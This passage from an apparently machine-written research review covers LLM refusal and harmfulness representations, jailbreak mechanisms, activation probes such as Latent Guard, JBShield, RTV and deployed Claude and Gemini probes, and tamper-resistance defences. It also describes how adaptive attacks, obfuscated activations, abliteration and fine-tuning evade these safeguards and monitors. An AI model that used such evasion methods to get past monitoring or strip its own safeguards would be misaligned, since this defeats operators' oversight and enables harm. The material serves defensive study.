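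Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, give two possible reasons a model might answer a harmful request. Its internal representations might not distinguish harmful requests well from harmless ones, or they might distinguish them but the model still fails to refuse. A detector that reads the harmfulness signal could catch the second kind of failure but not the first.

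The earliest evidence pointed to the second explanation. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, built a classifier from the activations of Vicuna 13B that separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 90% accuracy. They added one of two jailbreaks to the instructions, either a string of gibberish or a request to begin the answer in a compliant way. Vicuna's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 99% to 16% with the gibberish and to 65% with the request, but the classifier's accuracy stayed above 90%.

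Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested many more attacks and reached a different conclusion. They ran 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four models, then examined the types that worked. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks clearly lowered the similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and a harmfulness vector. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

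These two findings are compatible because a signal can weaken without crossing a classifier's threshold. Suppose harmful requests average 8 on some scale, harmless ones average 1, and the cut-off is 4. A jailbreak that lowers the harmful average to 6 weakens the signal, but the classifier still classifies most requests correctly.

Ball and colleagues may have measured refusal as well as harmfulness. They computed their vector at the tag that closes the instruction. This tag is part of the template, where Zhao and colleagues find that refusal dominates. Ball and colleagues were aware of this possibility and repeated the analysis with a vector averaged over all the instruction's tokens. The decreases were similar but smaller, except in MPT 7B.

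The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal didn't predict how well a jailbreak worked. Hiding the request among writing tasks, including a sonnet and a limerick, caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only 32.7% of the time on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, an attack that assigned the model an evil persona succeeded 96.9% of the time despite a fairly small drop. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the signal may not be the only way a jailbreak works, and they note that their evidence is correlational.

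Later studies suggest that attacks differ in which signals they suppress. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally suppressed the refusal signal but often left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasion, which rewrites a request to include reasons to comply, sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero, so the request looked harmless at both positions.

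In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found three patterns in successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. An attack that assigned the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active. An attack that disguised the request as computer code suppressed both signals. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. Oddly, the model still complied in that case, which shows that a high reading along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal.

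Chua and colleagues found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B were closely aligned in the middle layers but nearly at right angles in the late layers. Ball and colleagues measured in middle layers, so if their models have a similar structure, the drop they saw could partly reflect refusal.

Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the model was writing its answer. The harmfulness signal returned strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks and more weakly for the code attack. The refusal signal also returned, but by then the model was usually too far into a compliant answer to switch to refusing.

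### Where the connection breaks

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tested what happens between the request and the start of the answer. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same topic and form, then placed both in four roleplay scenarios. Across four models and two sets of requests, refusal rates for the harmful requests were between 41.0% and 99.4% without the scenarios and 10.4% or less with them.

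For each position, the researchers subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, first without roleplay (*r*) and then with it (*d*). They measured how much of the original difference remained:

share retained = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

If *r* is (4, 0) and *d* is (3, 1), the share is 12/16 = 0.75. If *d* is (0.4, 2), the share is 1.6/16 = 0.1, because most of *d* is perpendicular to *r*.

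In the late layers of three models, successful roleplay attacks left 75–80% of the difference between harmful and harmless requests intact at the request itself, but only 9–14% at the tokens that introduce the answer. When the model refused despite the roleplay, 26–30% remained at those later tokens.

Chowdhury and colleagues also intervened on the later tokens. At the best settings, adding back the missing difference restored refusal whenever roleplay had removed it. Removing the difference from ordinary harmful requests stopped up to 96.8% of refusals. They calculated the difference vectors from the same requests they tested, so these figures are probably optimistic. In a test on new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B with those from prompts without the scenario, which lowered harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points.

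These interventions show that activations at the start of the answer influence refusal. The researchers propose that roleplay blocks a signal travelling from the request, but the interventions don't show this. For the Llama and Qwen models, the roleplay prompts lacked a system message that the plain prompts had. But Gemma 2 9B, which had no system message in either condition, showed the same pattern, with 80% retained at the request and 11% at the start of the answer.

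In prefilling, an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. The model processes the request before those words, so they can't affect its activations on the request. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports that prefilling cut the refusal rate of Qwen 2.5 1.5B from 100% to 3%. A probe that estimates the probability of harm averaged 0.975 on the harmful requests the model then answered and 0.055 on harmless ones.

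Kwon then added the harmfulness direction to the activations while the model wrote its answer. Refusal rose to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same strength, so the signal could restore refusal, but not reliably. Part of the reason may be that any language model tends to continue the text it is given. In one of Kwon's tests, a base model without safety training depended on the forced opening in a similar way. The main experiments used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

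Roleplay and prefilling therefore seem to leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, while persuasion, rewriting a request or disguising it as code can suppress the signal. The evidence for suffixes is mixed. A defender can't assume that the signal persists under every jailbreak, but it does under some very effective ones.

### What fine-tuning changes

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether attackers remove the harmfulness signal when they train a model to stop refusing. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept harmful requests they hadn't seen in training, but the harmfulness score of those requests barely changed, even with the largest training set.

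Part of the refusal mechanism also remained. The researchers took the average activation on harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted and subtracted the average on accepted harmless requests. Adding this difference to the activations on other harmless requests still made the model refuse them, though the effect weakened slightly with more training. This result is compatible with Asif and Amiri's finding that fine-tuning moves activations on harmful requests away from the refusal cone, because the direction that causes refusal can persist even if harmful requests no longer activate it strongly enough.

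This was ordinary fine-tuning for compliance. An attacker who knew about a monitor on the harmfulness signal could also train the model to suppress that signal, which would be a harder test for the monitor.

### What "belief" can mean here

Zhao and colleagues call the harmfulness score, averaged over all layers, the model's "belief" that a request is harmful. In this sense, a model "believes" a request is harmful if its activations are closer to the average for known harmful requests than to the average for known harmless ones, which does not require the model to be aware of the harm or disapprove of it.

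The reply inversion task provides stronger evidence than a correlation would, because changing the signal changes the model's answer to a question about harm. Zhao and colleagues found similar results with several wordings of the question and on more than one model.

It is less clear how much the model's refusals depend on this signal. Steering along it caused far fewer refusals in two of Zhao's three models, and Kwon could restore only about half of the refusals with it.

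The signal may also reflect the wording of a request more than its likely consequences. Mishra and colleagues trained a classifier using only the words and word pairs in each prompt, on the same 200 examples they used for the activation score. Its output was nearly as strongly associated with the models' refusals as the activation score at the end of the request. With more examples, probes at that position separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well as classifiers that used a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. The signal may therefore be more like a summary of what anyone could infer from the text than a judgement hidden inside the model.

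Qwen2's harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm, more than its refusal direction does. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other risks, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. In the reply inversion task, steering requests about hate, harassment and violence away from that category's harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" every time. Using the direction for political campaigning instead changed it only 32% of the time, and using the average direction over all categories changed it 52% of the time.

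### What each side can do with the separation

Zhao's findings help explain existing attacks but do little to improve them. An attacker with the weights only needs to stop the model from refusing, which ablation and fine-tuning already did with few resources. The attacker can leave the harmfulness signal intact, because the model answers anyway once that signal no longer leads to refusal. Refusal is also easier to target because its direction is similar across kinds of harm, whereas an attacker trying to erase the harmfulness signal would need to handle each kind separately.

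Defenders learned where to look for a harmfulness signal that may survive an attack on refusal. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, which the operator of a hosted model could run on every request. The fine-tuning result is especially relevant to companies that let customers train hosted models, because these companies could still read the signal after a customer had trained the model not to refuse.

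Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returned during the answer, so operators could also read activations then. Their method, HARC, trains a model so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness and refusal signals together, before and during the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, it cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks by more than three quarters. They assumed that attackers could change their prompts but not the model's weights.

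An attacker who knows that the operator monitors the harmfulness signal can choose a method that lowers it, such as rewriting the request to be more persuasive. The attacker has to get past the monitoring as well as the model's refusal, but the same rewrite may defeat both.

Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the detector out. The signal could still help a company that hosts models uploaded by others, some of which may have had their refusals removed. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Llorente-Saguer that recovered a harm direction from 100 examples and found that it was still present after abliteration, though the direction varied with how the activations were combined.

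## Detecting harmful requests from a model's activations

Reading the harmfulness signal takes very little extra computation, because the model produces its activations anyway. Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built on this signal, did well in their main tests but much worse on less familiar requests. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built more elaborate detectors for their hosted models.

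### How Latent Guard classifies a request

Latent Guard computes the harmfulness score at the last token of the request by comparing the activation there with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues computed these averages from 100 requests of each kind. Latent Guard averages the score over all layers and flags the request if the result is positive. If a model had three layers, with scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the average would be 0.1 and Latent Guard would flag the request before the model began its response.

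The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. They tested both on requests that the chat model had handled incorrectly. The table shows the percentage each detector classified correctly, with Llama Guard 3 first and Latent Guard second.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
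| Harmful, answered after an adversarial suffix | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100.0 |
| Harmful, answered after persuasion | 0.0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Harmful, answered inside a jailbreak template | 76.0 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 100.0 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
| Harmless, refused | 84.4 / 100.0 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |

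Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons and tied in one. It did much better on persuasion, though it still missed 25% to 58% of those requests.

Latent Guard did worse on data unlike its 200 examples. On ToxicChat, a test set of conversations between users and AI, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught about a third of the unsafe messages, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2%. On a test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added a few examples of such content to the harmful average, that version caught 94.1%. An operator can therefore adapt Latent Guard to a new kind of harm with a few examples, but has to know which kind to expect.

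### Why false alarms have to match

The Llama 2 version of Latent Guard caught 72.7% of the unsafe ToxicChat messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. But it also flagged 64.7% of the safe messages, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 7.4%. Lowering any detector's threshold can catch more harmful requests, but it also flags more harmless ones.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones. A detector flags 60 of the harmful requests and 25 of the harmless ones, so it catches more harmful requests but also stops five times as many harmless ones. If the operator raises the threshold until the detector flags only 5 harmless requests, it may catch just 30 harmful ones, which is fewer than the model refuses at the same false alarm rate.

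In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues made this comparison for 38 activation-based detectors on 15 open-weight models. Their test set contained 1,712 harmful requests, reworded to look less harmful, and 536 harmless ones, reworded to look suspicious. For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused, which was 4.5% of them for the median model.

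The table shows the median share of harmful requests caught. The text classifiers use only the words of the request.

| Detector | Training examples per group | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | none | 32% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 100 | 23% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 2,000 | 32% |
| Small neural network, end of the request | 2,000 | 36% |
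| Text classifier using words and word pairs | 2,000 | 24% |
| Text classifier using a numerical summary | 2,000 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | trained separately | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method, end of the template | 100 | 44% |

In most of the models, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the model's own refusals did, and it never caught more. Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard in every model. It also did better on requests reworded to be persuasive, although Zhao and colleagues had found Latent Guard much better on those. They had compared the two at fixed thresholds, which probably explains part of the difference between the results.

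Standard tests would have missed these weaknesses. On new requests from the same sources as the training data, every activation-based detector scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time. On the reworded requests, Latent Guard did so only 62% of the time.

### A detector that copies the refusal

The best result in the table came from applying Latent Guard's method to the last token of the chat template. The median gain over refusal was 7.4 percentage points. (This is less than 44 − 32 because the median of the differences between pairs of numbers need not equal the difference between their medians.)

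Activations at the end of a model's template mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so a detector that reads them there tends to repeat the model's mistakes. For example, one harmless request asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Gemma 3 12B refused it and its detector flagged it, while Llama 3 8B answered it and its detector did not flag it.

A detector can catch more harmful requests than refusal does only by flagging some that the model answered:

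gain = (share answered × share of those flagged) − (share refused × share of those missed)

With the study's median figures, this is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.10. The value of this gain depends on what the flagged answers contained. Mishra and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase. They checked 135 answers that lacked such a phrase, all to harmful requests, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitised answers or refusals worded differently. This suggests that much of the gain came from refusals the phrase search had missed, although the sample was not limited to answers the detector had flagged.

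Training on more examples of harm made detectors at this position worse. A linear probe trained on 100 examples per group caught 8.2 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did, while one trained on 2,000 per group caught 2.5 points fewer. More examples should have helped if the probe had been detecting harmfulness.

In one comparison, detectors trained on more examples (2,000 per group) caught 47 to 57 percentage points more harmful requests than refusal did. This comparison matched the false alarm rates of the detectors and refusal only on harmless requests that contained alarming words. With its threshold set this way, the linear probe at the end of the request flagged 59% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models refused 4%.

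The study tested only simple detectors that read a single token before the answer starts, so more complex ones might do better. Refusal is also a poor baseline for a hosted model that a customer has trained to stop refusing, because even a detector that catches 23% of harmful requests is better than a model that refuses none. But an operator could instead run Llama Guard 3, which caught 40% and doesn't depend on the chat model's activations.

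### Attackers who know about the detector

Prefilling can't affect a detector that reads only the request. In a test of this attack, Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request, with no false alarms on ordinary harmless ones. But it worked well only on requests worded like its training data. Its average score for unsafe requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.97 with similar wording and 0.49 with other wording. Training on more varied requests improved detection but raised the false alarm rate on safe prompts that sound unsafe from 12% to 64%.

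Attacks that change the request can also change the activations that the detector checks. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes an earlier paper, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, in which Bailey and colleagues searched for attacks that made a model give harmful answers while its activations looked like those for harmless requests. These attacks got past the leading activation-based defences, including one that looked for unusual patterns across thousands of dimensions.

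An attacker can evade a probe because a model can produce a harmful answer from many different activations. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and a probe flags it when the first is above 3. The probe flags (4, 3) but not (2, 9). If a second number of 9 is enough to make the later layers produce a harmful answer, the probe misses the attack. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which gives an attacker many more ways to evade the probe.

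Derya and Sunar tested JBShield, a detector whose developers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings, even against attacks adapted to it. JBShield measures one signal for harmful content and another for jailbreaks, and flags a request only if both are high, so an attack has to lower only one of them to avoid detection.

In May 2026, Derya and Sunar reported that their adaptive attack on Llama 3 8B had an average success rate of 46.2% across five settings, and 53.4% in the best one. These rates count only requests for which the search produced a candidate attack. In the best setting, the search produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on about 47 of the 100. A second part of JBShield adjusts the model's activations instead of blocking requests, and attacks still got past it up to 30.7% of the time. Recalibrating the detector with between 10 and 50 examples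 of each kind didn't fix the weakness.

They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which takes 15 measurements of how closely a request's activations line up with the refusal direction, at several layers and tokens. It flags requests whose measurements form an unusual pattern. For a single measurement, the calculation would be

distance = |measurement − usual average| / usual standard deviation

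RTV uses the Mahalanobis distance, a version for several measurements that also accounts for how they normally vary together. If two layers usually give similar values, readings of 0.6 and 0.2 are suspicious even if each would be normal alone. The median distance was 7.1 for the attacks that had beaten JBShield and 2.7 for both ordinary harmful requests and harmless ones. RTV therefore detects signs of an attack, and the model itself still has to refuse plainly worded harmful requests.

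RTV scored a random attack of this kind above a random ordinary request about 99% of the time. When Derya and Sunar designed a new attack with full knowledge of RTV, it succeeded at most 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. This is a large improvement over JBShield, but Derya and Sunar were testing their own defence and focused on one model. JBShield had also looked strong in its developers' own adaptive tests.

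### Anthropic's probe for Claude

The attackers in these tests had the model's weights and knew how the detector worked. Users of a hosted model normally have neither. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic built it to stop its hosted model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

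The probe monitors every conversation while Claude writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, the system passes the conversation to the classifier, a smaller version of Claude that Anthropic trained for this purpose. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe needs little computation because it only takes a weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading all 46 layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

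Each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, even if the harmful part comes late. Ordinary training would therefore penalise the probe for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation. Anthropic's method instead gives most weight to the places where the probe's score is highest. It also averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm. For example, if the probe averaged over four tokens and raised an alarm when the average was above zero, scores of −4, 6, −4 and −4 would not raise one, because they average −1.5, but scores of 2, 3, 2 and 3 would, because they average 2.5.

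The researchers first tested the probe on about 7,000 saved conversations in which people had tried to extract dangerous information from a model. To compare the detectors fairly, they set each one to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the successful attacks, almost as few as the separate classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

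Anthropic then paid people to attack the full system by trying to get answers to eight questions about these weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produces answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the relevant detail an unprotected model would give. The table compares the system with three earlier ones, none of which used a probe.

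| System | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for requests and answers together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

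The clearest gain is lower computing costs. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent only about 5.5% of conversations to the classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of requests, and its false alarm rate was at most that high, since some of those requests may have been harmful.

The evidence on security is weaker because the attackers found so few vulnerabilities. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding no more than one would be about 12% at that rate and about 48% at the single classifier's rate. The four systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

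In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, nobody found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This doesn't prove that no such method exists. Attackers in the paid programme also found none against the two-classifier system, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind used the paper's findings when it deployed such probes in Gemini. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate security work. The study applied its probes only to the user's prompt, which may be extremely long.

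The simplest kind of detector averages its score over every token. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 5 per token and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is about −0.999, compared with −1 without the request. Another kind uses only the highest scores. It catches the request, but a harmless prompt with so many tokens is likely to contain a high score by chance. If one harmless token in a million scored high enough to trigger a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger one about 59% of the time.

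Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares it with the two simpler kinds and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the prompts.

| Test | Chosen probe | Average over all tokens | Highest scores only | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
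| Legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 17.5% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 44.0% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | |
| Short harmful requests | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 63.3% | 2.7% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 0.8% | 8.7% |
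| Requests disguised by another model | 42.5% | 47.6% | 3.9% | 20.7% |

The probe that used only the highest scores missed very few attacks but flagged 44% of very long harmless prompts, so it would be unusable in a public service. The chosen probe was about as accurate overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When the system sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts that the probe classified with the least confidence, the overall error was lower than with either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

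The chosen probe still missed 42.5% of disguised harmful requests. A language model had rewritten each request once, and Kramár and colleagues had checked that the new version led to a harmful answer. They acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

These results are consistent with Latent Guard's poor performance, because both companies trained their probes to detect a narrow area of misuse, combined readings from many tokens, and could send doubtful cases to a stronger classifier.

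Both companies' probes also draw less on refusal research than Latent Guard does. They are trained on labelled examples of misuse and need neither a refusal direction nor a separate harmfulness direction. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes back to 2016, eight years before Arditi and colleagues published their work on refusal. Operators could probably have built similar detectors without that work, so only part of the benefit comes from understanding refusal.

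### Who controls the detector

Users of a hosted model can't switch off a probe, but anyone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Doing so takes less effort than removing refusal because it requires no edits to the weights, and it doesn't change the model's abilities.

An operator can also keep the details of a probe secret. Users of Claude or Gemini see only the responses to their requests, so they can't measure how close an attempt came to evading the probe. Meanwhile, the operator can watch for accounts that keep triggering alarms. Secrecy rules out attacks that require direct access to the model's activations, such as the one on JBShield. But a persistent attacker can still succeed, as one person did by finding a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's system after about 30 hours.

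Keeping a detector secret is less useful when a company hosts an open-weight model. An attacker can download the same model, build a similar detector from public examples, and practise against it privately. This would take little data, since Latent Guard needs only 200 examples, but an attack that works on the attacker's detector might not work on the company's.

Being able to update a detector matters because every detector tested here missed some attacks. Anthropic found two kinds of attack that its previous system missed, and designed the new one to catch them. A better detector would achieve less for an open-weight model, because the people most likely to misuse the model have no reason to install it. The developer has to protect such a model by changing the model itself, for example by using probes during training.

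## Safeguards that change what lies behind refusal

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. Developers can instead make the knowledge hard to recover, disrupt harmful answers as the model writes them, or keep dangerous material out of the training data. Some of these methods are also meant to withstand fine-tuning, which got past every defence tested in Brugere and colleagues' benchmark.

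### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed TAR (tampering attack resistance), which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or a method that suppresses knowledge of a hazardous subject. The software then copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how unsafe the copy has become. It uses the result to adjust the original model, and repeats this with many different attacks. The training minimises

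loss = *a* × (unsafety of the copy after the attack) + *b* × (loss of ordinary ability)

The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts. Working out exactly how a change to the original would carry through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take too much computing. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights:

attacked weights = original weights + shift

Under this approximation, any change that would make the attacked copy safer is also the right change to make to the original.

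The measure of unsafety turned out to matter a great deal. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction error on hazardous text as large as possible. The model learned to make the error jump in the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They had more success with entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of *p* × ln *p*)

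TAR trains the attacked copy of the model to stay unsure about hazardous text, and this eventually impeded the attacker throughout the simulated attack. Entropy measures this uncertainty. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. At 50% each, it is about 0.69, the highest possible value for two tokens.

The main tests used Llama 3 8B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method that suppresses knowledge by altering the model's activations on hazardous text. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, typically 500 steps long.

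| Subject | No defence | RMU, before attack | RMU, after attack | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

RMU seemed to remove the knowledge, but fine-tuning brought most of it back. TAR kept scores close to chance after most attacks, though some attacks unlike those in its training still worked. It also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by 7.5 to 12.6 percentage points, which is a large loss for a general-purpose model.

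TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against Llama 3 8B with TAR and 72.5% against the ordinary version. TAR also lowered the model's score for conversation quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10, even before the attacks.

### A model that breaks when misused

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which lets an attacker fine-tune a model but makes the fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. An attacker who removes the safeguards should then have a model too poor to be useful.

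A fine-tuning step on harmful examples moves the weights against *g*, the gradient of the model's error on those examples. If *h* is the gradient of its error on harmless text, the same step changes that error by roughly

change in harmless error ≈ −(step size) × (*g* · *h*)

In an ordinary model, the two gradients often partly agree, because both kinds of text require good grammar and general knowledge. SEAM trains the model so that they point in opposing directions. Suppose *g* is (2, 0), *h* is (−1.5, 1) and the step size is 0.1. The attacker's step then lowers the error on harmful examples by about 0.4 but raises the error on harmless text by about 0.3. SEAM also raises the model's error on harmful answers before release, so the attacker has to train the model further and damages it more in the process.

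Wang, Zhu and Wang report that SEAM worked against a range of fine-tuning attacks. They do not establish how well it would work against an attacker who trains for one harmful task while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

### Abliteration gets past both

TAR and SEAM are designed to resist attackers who fine-tune a model on harmful examples, but an attacker can remove a refusal direction without fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues argue that both defences assume a model has to learn harmful behaviour through fine-tuning, although pretraining has already supplied much of the knowledge.

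They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with harmful requests from three public collections. Without an attack, the protected models complied with fewer than 10% of the requests. As in their tests of ART, they tried 96 versions of the abliteration edit on each request and counted the attack as successful if any version worked. The table compares these results with the average for a single edit chosen at random.

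| Requests | SEAM, one random edit | SEAM, any of 96 edits | TAR, one random edit | TAR, any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4% | 73% | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | 4% | 96% | 13% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 5% | 93% | 30% | 77% |

The high figures for SEAM depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every edit had an independent 4% chance of success on every request, the chance that at least one of 96 would succeed is

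1 − 0.96^96 ≈ 98%

This is close to the 96% on AdvBench. To match these rates, an attacker would have to run up to 96 edited models and pick out the useful answers. That is feasible because the edits need no training, but it is less convenient than downloading one model that always complies. However, a real attacker would test the edits and keep a good one, so the columns for a random edit understate the danger. With 20 random edits, the success rate against SEAM was already between 39% and 56%.

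The figures for TAR are uncertain because the paper reports two different sets and doesn't explain the difference. The table uses the paper's breakdown by model size and number of edits, where abliteration's success rate against TAR is 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. In the paper's main results, the rates are 62% and 33%. By either set of figures, TAR held up better than SEAM against an attacker who used all 96 edits. With a single random edit, SEAM held up better, most clearly on HarmBench.

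The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In a separate test on BeaverTails with a different automatic judge, abliteration succeeded 83% of the time against TAR, compared with 26% in the table. It succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. It is therefore safer to conclude that abliteration gets past both defences than to say how much TAR reduces its success rate.

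Part of TAR's apparent resistance may come from damage to the model. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. Abliteration extracted harmful answers from the SEAM model but lowered its MMLU score only to 61.5%, so it did not trigger the collapse that SEAM is designed to cause during fine-tuning.

SEAM also did little against fine-tuning in these tests. An attack with 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, succeeded 76.6% of the time on the undefended model, 73.4% with SEAM and 50.4% with TAR. SEAM may have done poorly because training on the harmless examples would repair some of the damage that the harmful ones cause. Adding ART to either defence made abliteration less successful, but no combination brought the success rate close to that of an unattacked model.

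TAR and SEAM both work with gradients and examples, and neither requires an understanding of how a model refuses. Tamirisa and colleagues trace the general idea to a 2023 proposal by Henderson and colleagues, published before anyone had described a refusal direction. Here, research on refusal gave defenders a test that exposed a weakness, but it also gave attackers the same method.

### Circuit breakers

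Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed stopping a harmful answer while the model is producing it. Refusal depends on the model detecting a harmful request and declining it, but a circuit breaker should work even when that fails, much as an electrical one cuts the current whatever caused the fault.

Their main method is representation rerouting. It trains a model on harmful and harmless text while keeping a copy of the original for comparison. On harmful text, it pushes the new activations towards a right angle with the original ones. On harmless text, it keeps the two close together. The harmful part of the loss is

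loss = max(0, cos(new activation, original activation))

Suppose the original activation on some harmful text is (3, 4). If the new activation is also (3, 4), the cosine similarity is 1 and so is the loss. If training moves it to (4, −3), the similarity is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, and so is the loss. The later layers learned to continue a harmful answer from activations like (3, 4) and can't do it well from (4, −3), so the output tends to become nonsense.

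This method uses the model's internals directly, but the developer needs only examples of harmful and harmless text, not a refusal direction or an explanation of what the activations mean.

Representation rerouting did little damage to ordinary use in Tamirisa and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, where the conversation score was 8.0, compared with 8.1 for the original model. However, it withstood fine-tuning less well than ordinary refusal training did. After the five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time on the rerouted model, compared with 72.5% on the ordinary model.

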